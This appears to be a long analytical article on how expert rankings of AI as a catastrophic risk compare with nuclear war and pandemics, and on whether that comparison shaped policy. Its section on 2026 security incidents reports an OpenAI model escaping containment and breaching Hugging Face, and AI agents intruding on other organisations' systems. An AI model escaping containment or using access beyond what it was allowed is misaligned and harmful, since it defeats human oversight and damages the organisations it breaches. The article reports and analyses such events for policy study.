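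Anderson contrasts the report's 3% with an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is one person's opinion rather than a panel's median, but the tournament's participants had underestimated AI progress, so there was a good case for asking forecasters again.

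In the Stanford Medicine interview in June, Murray had said that it probably does not matter whether the risk of extinction is 1%, 5% or 10%, because any of these would be a real danger of catastrophe that deserves to be taken seriously. This is a persuasive reason to put AI on the list, but its position in the order depends on which percentage is used. If extinction means the loss of 540 billion healthy years, a 1% chance is an expected loss of 5.4 billion years, about a quarter of the loss from obesity, while a 10% chance is an expected loss of 54 billion, more than twice the loss from obesity.

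The commission also recommended a permanent monitor to repeat the assessment and report to meetings such as the G20 and the Munich Security Conference. If the monitor used the same questions each time, it could show whether a change in the expected loss from AI came from new odds or a new way of calculating it.

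## What moved the rankings

Since 2008, AI's place in expert rankings has ranged from joint first to 31st. The table below lists the main rankings by date, plus two from the insurance industry. AXA asks thousands of experts to rank emerging risks by their potential impact on society over the next five to ten years (Claims Journal, *Climate, Geopolitical Conflict and Cyber Risks Top Concerns in Latest AXA Survey*, 2024). Allianz ranks risks to business. A dash marks a missing entry.

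| Year | Panel | Measure | Horizon | AI | Nuclear war or nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference guests | Chance of extinction | To 2100 | Joint 1st of 8 | 5th |
| 2015 | Global Challenges Foundation | Odds of infinite impact | 100 years | No fixed place (0–10%) | 0.005% |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | No end date | 5% each time | Not asked |
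| 2020 | Toby Ord | Odds of existential catastrophe | 100 years | 1st (1 in 10) | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Chance of global catastrophe | To 2100 | 2nd | 1st |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Chance of extinction | To 2100 | 1st | 2nd |
| 2022 | Specialists, each in their own field | Chance of global catastrophe | To 2100 | 1st | 2nd |
| 2024 | United Nations respondents | Importance | – | 17th of 28 | 16th (weapons of mass destruction) |
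| 2024, 2025, 2026 | World Economic Forum respondents | Severity | Two years | 29th, 31st, 30th | 31st, 23rd, 28th (weapons item) |
| 2024, 2025, 2026 | World Economic Forum respondents | Severity | Ten years | 6th, 6th, 5th | 26th, 19th, 20th (weapons item) |
| 2024, 2025, 2026 | AXA's experts | Top emerging risks | Five to ten years | 4th, 4th, 1st | 2nd, 2nd, 3rd (geopolitical instability) |
| 2025, 2026 | Allianz's respondents | Risks to business | – | 10th, 2nd | – |
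| 2026 | Foreign-policy experts (Council on Foreign Relations) | Likelihood and impact on the United States | One year | Top tier, as part of a cyberattack | No separate item |
| 2026 | Lancet Commission | Extinction risk, then healthy years lost | To 2100 | Top class | Top class |

AI's rank has varied more with the measure and the time horizon than with the year. In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI's ranks for the two horizons are more than 20 places apart, but neither has changed by more than two places from one year to the next.

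### Same people, new panels and new wording

The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from the same people answering the same question twice. Ord did this informally in his 2024 lecture, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did it quantitatively in 2026. AI Impacts, the Forum, the United Nations and AXA provide weaker evidence because they repeat questions with similar groups rather than the same people.

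A new panel can make experts seem more alarmed even if nobody has changed their mind. In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reported that most of the national security specialists on its panel thought the risk of an AI catastrophe met or exceeded the level they would tolerate in pursuit of AI leadership. Nobody had asked them that question before, so the result doesn't show whether their views had changed.

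In a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland, 272 experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*. That is about 70 times the 0.3% that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave for the same date. But the survey counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts", while the panel's threshold was about 800 million deaths.

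Two American polls from September 2026 show how much wording alone can change an answer. CBS News and YouGov found that 55% of adults wanted AI companies to slow down or stop development. Quinnipiac University found 77% about a week later. Public opinion probably did not shift by 22 percentage points in that time. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) prints both questions. Quinnipiac's options for slowing and stopping included the words "until their safety can be evaluated", which made them sound temporary and reasonable. The CBS options had no such condition.

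### Did scholars of extinction always put AI first?

One hypothesis is that people who study human extinction ranked AI above nuclear war from the start, and that what changed later was mostly how many other groups listed AI at all.

The first half is broadly right for the worst outcomes, as the 2008 survey and Ord's table show. The 2015 report is less clear because its range for AI started at zero. The order was different for lesser disasters. At a billion deaths, the Oxford medians put nuclear war joint second and AI joint fifth.

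These early rankings are also not independent. Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord all worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and the 2015 odds drew on the 2008 survey. The superforecasters' 2022 estimates are better evidence because few of the forecasters had links to effective altruism. They also rated AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, though they gave much lower odds than Ord did.

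The second half of the hypothesis fits the dates up to about 2024. The US Congress listed AI among six catastrophic hazards in 2022, the World Economic Forum gave it a separate item in its 2024 report, and the United Nations included it in its first survey, also in 2024. Some of the concern was older. The Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) shows that a general item for adverse technological advances ranked eighth among risks over the next ten years in the 2022 report, well before ChatGPT was released. The Global Challenges Foundation moved in the other direction, dropping its AI chapter in 2024 and later bringing back only a military version.

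After 2024, the addition of AI to the lists no longer explains its rise, because it rose on lists that already included it. Carrier Management (2026) reported that AI went from tenth to second in the Allianz ranking between 2025 and 2026, the largest jump of any risk that year. AI also rose from fourth to first among AXA's experts, and from 13th to eighth in the Forum's count of likely crises.

### Advances in AI

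In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. Repeated rankings can't show whether this changed expert opinion about the danger of AI, because AI Impacts ran its first survey that year and the Forum's ranking had no AI item. When another team put a similar question to AI researchers in 2019, the median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was lower than in 2016.

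The effect of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is easier to test because AI Impacts surveyed researchers before and after it. In the later survey, researchers expected very capable machines much sooner, but their estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists wrote more about AI in January 2024 but did not move its Doomsday Clock. Faster progress therefore changed experts' expectations of what AI would do, and how much they discussed it, more than their judgment of its danger.

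The advances of 2025 and 2026 coincided with larger changes, but mainly in surveys about near-term or general concern. Allianz's and AXA's respondents ranked AI much higher than before, and the United Nations reported in September 2026 that concerns about AI and frontier technologies had risen "sharply" since its first survey. The Forum's severity ranks for AI moved by only one place in its 2026 report. Carrier Management described the Forum's results and Allianz's, published the same month, as a stark contrast. The difference must be partly because Allianz ranks threats to companies, which were adopting AI quickly and could suffer from its errors without any global disaster.

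Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) attributes AI's first place among AXA's experts to the speed at which it is transforming economies and to uncertainty about the effects. Of the experts who put AI among their top risks, 54% thought it was emerging rapidly and only 9% thought public authorities were well prepared. The general public also ranked AI higher, moving it from seventh place to second, so the rise cannot be due only to something peculiar to insurance professionals. But AXA combines AI with "big data" in one item, so respondents who worried about privacy or biased credit scores would have picked it too.

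### The panel that answered twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel provides the most direct evidence of people revising their views. In summer 2025 it asked how important AI would be by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to compare inventions. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is for events like the rise of humans.

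The panel answered again in its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

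Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The average rose modestly, but many individual revisions went in opposite directions. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 of a level to 0.17. Nine months of events seem to have changed forecasts more than months of organised argument about extinction did in the 2022 tournament, where neither group moved much. However, people may find it easier to revise their answers to this question than to one about extinction.

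That question was about importance, and a technology can be important without being dangerous. Superforecasters, who raised their estimate of AI's importance the most, were also more optimistic than experts. In the same wave, 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. The revision therefore supports the claim that progress changed people's expectations, but it cannot show that they became more afraid.

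The institute's summary of Wave 8 gives no reasons for the shift, but the timing suggests it was technical progress. METR, which tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. When the wave opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the expected increase had already happened.

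Wave 9, a few weeks later, collected forecasters' reasons for their risk estimates, but not their reasons for changing them. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one argument was that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, and that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Those forecasters might lower their odds of the worst outcome after a frightening but limited accident.

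### COVID-19

The pandemic only briefly raised the rank of infectious diseases in the Forum's survey. The United Nations surveys show a similar decline, with the perceived importance of biological risks and new pandemics falling more than that of any other risk between 2024 and 2026.

No series shows that COVID-19 changed expert estimates of the danger from AI. The median estimate in AI Impacts' surveys was 5% both before and after the worst of the pandemic. Ord finished *The Precipice* too early to take much account of COVID-19.

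COVID-19 may have had a small, indirect effect on AI's rank as the pandemic receded in memory. Biological risks and new pandemics both ranked above AI in the 2024 United Nations survey. If both dropped below AI by 2026, AI would gain two places even if nobody had changed their opinion of it.

### The invasion of Ukraine and later wars

Several measures of concern about war rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Bulletin's board moved its clock closer to midnight in January 2023, mainly because of the invasion. The share of AXA's experts who named geopolitical unrest as the top risk rose from 9% in 2023 to 16% in 2024, according to Claims Journal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S. Southern Border* reported that five conflicts were rated both highly likely and high in impact in the survey for 2025, the most since the survey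 began in 2008. The survey for 2026 also had five.

The largest shift came in the second United Nations survey, where large-scale war rose 16 places between 2024 and 2026 in a ranking of how soon 28 risks might occur. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that 36% of respondents expected such a war within one year and 76% within seven. *聯合國報告：「大規模戰爭」飆升16名成全球最迫切政治風險 36%憂「一年內波及」* (吳, 2026) reports that war was also the only risk in the top six for importance, urgency, links to other risks and lack of institutional preparation.

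Other series did not show the same shift. The superforecasters surveyed in 2024 gave lower odds of a nuclear disaster than the 2022 tournament implied, despite two more years of war in Ukraine. The Forum's weapons item rose in the two-year ranking in 2025 but fell back in 2026. Large-scale war and nuclear war are also different items, so respondents can expect a major war soon and still think nobody will use a nuclear weapon in it.

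The wars are a poor explanation for AI's rise. If anything, they should have pushed AI down the lists by drawing attention away from it, yet concern about war and AI rose together in the United Nations survey. The wars might have raised AI's ranking by making people think of AI weapons and cyberattacks, but respondents with that worry could just as easily have given war the higher score.

### How a rank can fall while the danger grows

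One risk can rise in a ranking only if others fall. When large-scale war climbed 16 places in the United Nations ranking, each of the 16 risks it overtook dropped a place unless it overtook another risk. A risk could therefore fall even if respondents thought it was more urgent than before.

In 2025 AXA's experts ranked climate change first, geopolitical instability second, cybersecurity third and AI fourth, according to Atlas Magazine. In 2026 AI moved to first, pushing each of the others down one place. The same change could occur if concern about all four had grown and concern about AI had grown fastest, so the lower rank for geopolitical instability does not show that experts had become less worried about war.

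AI has never ranked higher than 29th on the World Economic Forum's two-year list, so war has not pushed AI itself off the top. The closest case is misinformation, which the Forum describes as partly a product of advances in AI. Misinformation led the list in the 2024 and 2025 reports, then fell to second in 2026, behind geoeconomic confrontation. It could have lost first place even if respondents thought it had become slightly worse, for example, if its average score rose from 5.0 to 5.1 while that of geoeconomic confrontation rose from 4.6 to 5.3.

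This conflict was economic, while state-based armed conflict fell from third to fifth in the same ranking. Yet the share of respondents who expected a turbulent or stormy two years rose by 14 percentage points, to 50%. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed foreign-policy experts a few weeks after the Forum's survey. Paul Stares, who directed the Council's survey, said the experts' anxiety about conflict was undiminished, according to *Middle East Conflict, Russia-Ukraine War, and U.S.-Venezuela Tensions*. The fall in armed conflict's rank therefore doesn't show that the world had become safer.

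A panel's probability for AI can rise from 2% to 3% whatever happens to its probability for war, but AI's rank relative to war depends on both.

### Warnings from AI developers

The best-known warning, the statement of May 2023, came six months after ChatGPT's release, so either could have caused any change later that year. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of disaster did not rise. The Forum's respondents first ranked AI as a separate risk that September, so there is no earlier rank for comparison. The warnings are easier to connect with AI's inclusion in lists of risks than with estimates of how likely disaster is, because they gave organisations a respectable reason to include it. But the Forum could have added AI because of ChatGPT alone.

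Some forecasters did respond to a developer's actions. In Wave 9, forecasters were asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. Those who expected this to happen early treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had already reached a dangerous level. Withholding a product means giving up revenue, so it is a more credible signal than a signature. But other forecasters argued that voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary.

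In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. His appeal made the news three days before the United Nations published its second report, too late to have influenced the answers. News followed in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle took the result as a sign that unease had spread beyond safety campaigners. The survey has no earlier round with the same question, so it cannot show whether Amodei or anyone else changed the researchers' minds.

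### The security incidents of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hendrix describes further cases in which AI agents run by Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. These incidents gave sceptics concrete examples of AI systems doing real harm outside a laboratory. They are an obvious possible explanation for AI's high position in the autumn rankings.

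AI was already rising in several surveys before the incidents, which came too late to affect most of the rankings. Allianz published its ranking in January 2026. The World Economic Forum had finished collecting answers the previous September, and the expert panel completed Wave 9 in June. The Institute for Security and Technology also finished before the disclosures. MIT and the University of Queensland released their findings about a week after the news from Hugging Face, too soon for experts to have completed repeated rounds of questions in between. The Lancet Commission used odds from 2022.

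Only the second United Nations survey and AXA's 2026 survey might reflect the incidents. The United Nations published on 15 September and AXA a month later, but neither the United Nations' summary nor Ipsos gives the dates when people responded. The incidents could explain much of AI's move to first place in AXA's survey if its experts responded in August, but none of it if they responded in the spring.

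Opinion polls are also inconclusive. In January, Fox News found that 59% of American voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. In October, The Economist and YouGov found that 71% thought AI was advancing too quickly. The 12-point difference fits the idea that the incidents alarmed people, but the pollsters asked different questions. A voter might accept how quickly offices adopt chatbots and still object to how quickly companies build stronger models.

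The Forum usually collects its survey answers in late summer and publishes them in January, so its 2027 report should let readers compare similar panels from before and after the first incidents. But Amodei called for a slowdown in the same season, so a higher rank for AI could reflect the incidents, his warning or the technology's continued progress.

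## Whether the comparison helped or distorted policy

Comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics could affect policy by changing what people worry about, where money goes, which rules governments copy, and whether people trust the estimated probabilities. Researchers have run experiments on public worry, but the evidence for the other effects comes mainly from the timing of events, budgets and the details of particular proposals.

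### Do stories about extinction distract the public?

After the 2023 statement, some critics argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. In an editorial that June, the journal *Nature* compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and said it helped technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening arguments for regulation, as Price recounts in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Britain's House of Lords also thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, although the Lords did not rule out a catastrophe.

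*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps: a supposed effect, such as more hype and investment, must be real, talk of extinction must have caused it, and it must take effort away from present harms. Investment in AI did grow, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it may have caused the talk of extinction as well. Even if the talk did attract investors, regulators would not necessarily do less about bias or fraud.

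Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such stories change what the public worries about. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses before collecting answers, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

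Each participant was in one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. These are the main effects of the existential headlines:

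| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted *P* value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
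| Likelihood of immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small *P* value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and the adjustment accounts for the large number of hypotheses. The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, but only by about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Most estimates for immediate harm also rose. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

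Study 2's result on impact is the best evidence for distraction. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its results are consistent with a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely, at least among Americans. Study 2 also differed in that half its participants were British and each participant rated only one statement about immediate harms, while those in Study 3 rated all of them.

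Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary of their results. But their experiments measured the effect of five headlines on people who answered questions right after reading them, and months of news coverage could have a different effect. The experiments also tested stories about existential risk in general, so they can't isolate any added effect of comparing AI with nuclear war.

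Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns built on them have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. The first two authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the team supported its conclusions with message tests. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults that September. About eight in ten wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers, and a similar share wanted it to keep AI under human control, so most evidently held both concerns.

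### Attention among officials

Survey respondents can give every danger a high rating, but officials have limited time and staff. A minister who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on biased hiring software. The Zurich experiments are therefore weak evidence about officials. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people think about chatbots, reaches the same conclusion. It adds that the results don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

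The record from 2023 is mixed. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that extreme risks had strongly distracted policymakers from other harms. At the Bletchley summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extreme dangers, and one was on democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers argued, reasonably, that a summit should concentrate on dangers no country can manage alone and that other bodies were already working on the rest, but delegates still spent most of those sessions on disasters that had not happened.

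Attention to AI could also come at the expense of the older dangers. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported in September that fear of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the American and Chinese presidents' next meeting. That could leave them less time for nuclear arsenals, although a discussion of AI in nuclear command would cover both. The comparison with nuclear war can't fully explain the agenda, because the meeting followed the summer's security incidents and calls from company heads for a slowdown.

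### The fall in nuclear funding

Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues fell by two thirds in three years. These yearly totals come from *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question that relies on the Peace and Security Funding Map for its answer:

| Year | Philanthropic funding |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
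| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

The best-known loss of nuclear security funding came when the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, left the field. According to its *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, then committed another $100 million for 2015 to 2020. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts its grants in the later period at around $20 million a year, which would be roughly a third of all philanthropic money in the field. The programme closed after a final $30 million for 2021 to 2023.

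The MacArthur Foundation said it ended its nuclear programme because the programme had failed to reach a very ambitious goal, set in 2015, of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that by 2021 the board could no longer see "a line of sight" to that goal, though it acknowledged significant evidence that the groups it funded had made a difference. The programme was one of several "Big Bets", which the foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* describes as time-limited by design. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* shows that the other three, on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate, were also due to end between 2024 and 2026. A preference for funding AI over nuclear work would not explain why the foundation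 ended all four.

The timing is also evidence against AI as the cause. Annual funding fell by 60% between 2018 and 2020. MacArthur announced its exit in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and almost two years before the 2023 statement.

AI may still have made it harder for nuclear groups to replace the lost money. By August 2026, the menu on the web page for the MacArthur Foundation's *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) listed "AI Opportunity" among the foundation's Big Bets. MacArthur left the nuclear field before it entered AI, but that doesn't necessarily mean it moved money from one to the other, and the new programme's name suggests at least as much interest in AI's benefits as in catastrophe. Even so, nuclear groups hoping for MacArthur's return now have to compete with AI for its funding.

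Interest in extreme risks also brought new donors to nuclear work. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a funding gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023, after counting new funders such as Longview. Longview advises donors on both AI safety and nuclear weapons, so these donors were presented with the two causes together. Toma warned that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field was already badly underfunded.

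Governments supply most of the money for reducing nuclear risk, and foundations supply only a small part. Governments have also become major funders of AI safety. In 2023 Britain gave its AI taskforce an initial £100 million, several times all the philanthropic nuclear funding recorded for 2021. Governments could find money for AI quickly, but this doesn't show that they took it from nuclear security, which has its own budgets in energy and defence ministries.

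Pandemic preparedness depends mainly on public health budgets and international aid. The Lancet Commission counted the collapse of that aid among its 15 major catastrophic threats, and grants for AI safety are much too small to account for a loss on that scale. Donors also kept funding work on the present harms of AI. In November 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for that work.

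### Inspectors for AI

The nuclear comparison has influenced proposals for rules more visibly. After the 2023 statement, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the commission that regulates American nuclear plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found 43 works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, and the IAEA was among the most popular models.

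IAEA inspectors try to detect whether a country has diverted enough civilian nuclear material to make a weapon, early enough for other governments to react. Under arms-control treaties, by contrast, each side checks whether its rival is keeping to limits they have both accepted. Panda and McKeon (2026) complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow from nuclear history for AI often move freely between the two. An inspectorate for every country's data centres would resemble the IAEA, while an agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit the training of large models would resemble an arms-control treaty.

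Both kinds of check need something physical to inspect, and advanced chips are the best candidate for AI. In a work included in Hatz's review, Baker argues that verification could be made no harder than problems already overcome in nuclear verification if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

The nuclear model fits AI poorly in other ways. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to find than uranium, and counting chips doesn't stop people copying finished models. Reactor fuel has a normal civilian use and a recognisable military one, but the same AI model can write advertisements and find weaknesses in a power grid. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that this breadth of uses is reason enough to reject the nuclear model. Governments also disagree about the danger from AI, whereas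 Hiroshima left little doubt about what an atomic bomb would do.

Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) examines a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing power. Laboratories and data centres would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint office would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. Neither country would have to stop training, but each would get warning of what the other was doing, which could be useful if neither expected a small lead to last.

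Daley objects to easy optimism mainly because the solutions interfere with one another. More access gives more assurance but also exposes commercial and military secrets. If the parties hide more, doubts remain, and domestic opponents can use those doubts to demand still more access. Better software for analysing the records would catch more cheating but also reveal more secrets.

Something similar happened in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, not a scientific finding. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Panda likewise thinks that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle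 to nuclear verification.

Domestic rules are easier to copy. Nuclear regulators can require an operator to show that a plant's risks are below a fixed limit, and several works in Hatz's review recommend the same approach for AI developers. To apply it to loss of control, developers and regulators would first have to agree on how to measure that risk.

AI also resembles nuclear weapons in the power it gives individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the heads of a few companies have much the same power over whether to release models that could help others cause mass harm. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and a government could require the same for AI releases without a treaty. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also think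 governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing an international system.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 statement, later used the nuclear comparison differently. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted the doctrine of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under the original doctrine, neither of two nuclear powers attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. They reason that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, so the state would disable the project before it succeeded. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence.

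The two doctrines share the idea that vulnerability can keep rivals cautious. But nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack, and a nuclear attack is hard to miss. Sabotage would have to come earlier, while the rival was still building, and would be based on intelligence about how close the rival was to finishing, so a mistaken judgement could start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

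Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also argue, in *Against racing to AGI*, that better security for AI companies, though otherwise desirable, could make the standoff more dangerous. A state can quietly sabotage a rival's data centre with a cyberattack, but if the rival's defences became good enough to prevent this, only missiles would be left. Each side would then be threatening to bomb the other to stop its AI project.

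The same nuclear history has also encouraged racing. Besides the commission that recommended a new Manhattan Project, Gibbons cites Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, who in February 2025 called the competition in AI "Manhattan Project 2". Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

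This is the strongest evidence that the comparison has distorted policy. People who compared AI with the bomb to encourage caution also supplied a familiar argument for building AI first. The race also has other causes, since AI would bring commercial and military advantages whatever it was compared to. Hatz gives a better reason to keep studying nuclear history, which is that failures are instructive too. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

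### The slowdown debate of 2026

That failure is relevant to the argument over slowing AI. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, because no company or country would do so alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

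The request contains no nuclear comparison, but some signatories added one in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that builds better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes more than one other to split. The comparison describes the fear well but doesn't show how close the danger is.

China dismissed the idea of a slowdown as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. The complaint resembles the Soviet objection of 1946. If American companies are ahead when everyone slows down, they could keep their lead. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that rivals can't be expected to find such an arrangement fair. They add that the later nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to limit the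 number of nuclear states.

An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, because companies would have to agree as well as states. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that engineers have nevertheless started work on technical methods for slowing the race. Panda favours preparing such methods even when an agreement looks unlikely, so that they exist if the politics change. In this part of the debate, nuclear history has been useful mainly for its practical warnings.

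### Why the largest risk need not get the next dollar

Rankings can also mislead governments about money. A government with $100 million to spend needs to know how much the money would reduce each danger, and a ranking by size doesn't tell it. Suppose that AI has a 3% chance of causing a global catastrophe, that engineered pandemics have a 1% chance, and that either would kill the same number of people. The figures below are invented:

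| Danger | Risk now | After the first $100 million | After the second $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 2.95% | 2.90% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1% | 0.80% | 0.77% |

The first $100 million should go to pandemics, although AI is three times as likely to cause a catastrophe, because it removes 0.2 percentage points of risk there and only 0.05 if spent on AI. This may be because nobody has yet paid for cheap pandemic measures such as a stockpile of masks, while the known ways of making AI safer are expensive or uncertain.

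A second $100 million for pandemics would reduce the risk by only 0.03 points, so that money should go to AI instead. If an AI catastrophe would kill five times as many people as a pandemic, even the first $100 million would prevent slightly more expected deaths if spent on AI than on pandemics. A government could make any of these decisions without changing its view of which danger is more likely.

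Comparing risks is harder when one measure affects two dangers. Rendall and colleagues explain how an AI race could make nuclear war more likely. States might hand more of their nuclear decisions to software, especially weaker states that feared falling behind. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch. A state might also fear that a rival's AI would soon find its submarines or stop its missiles, and even an unfounded fear could make it quicker to fire in a crisis.

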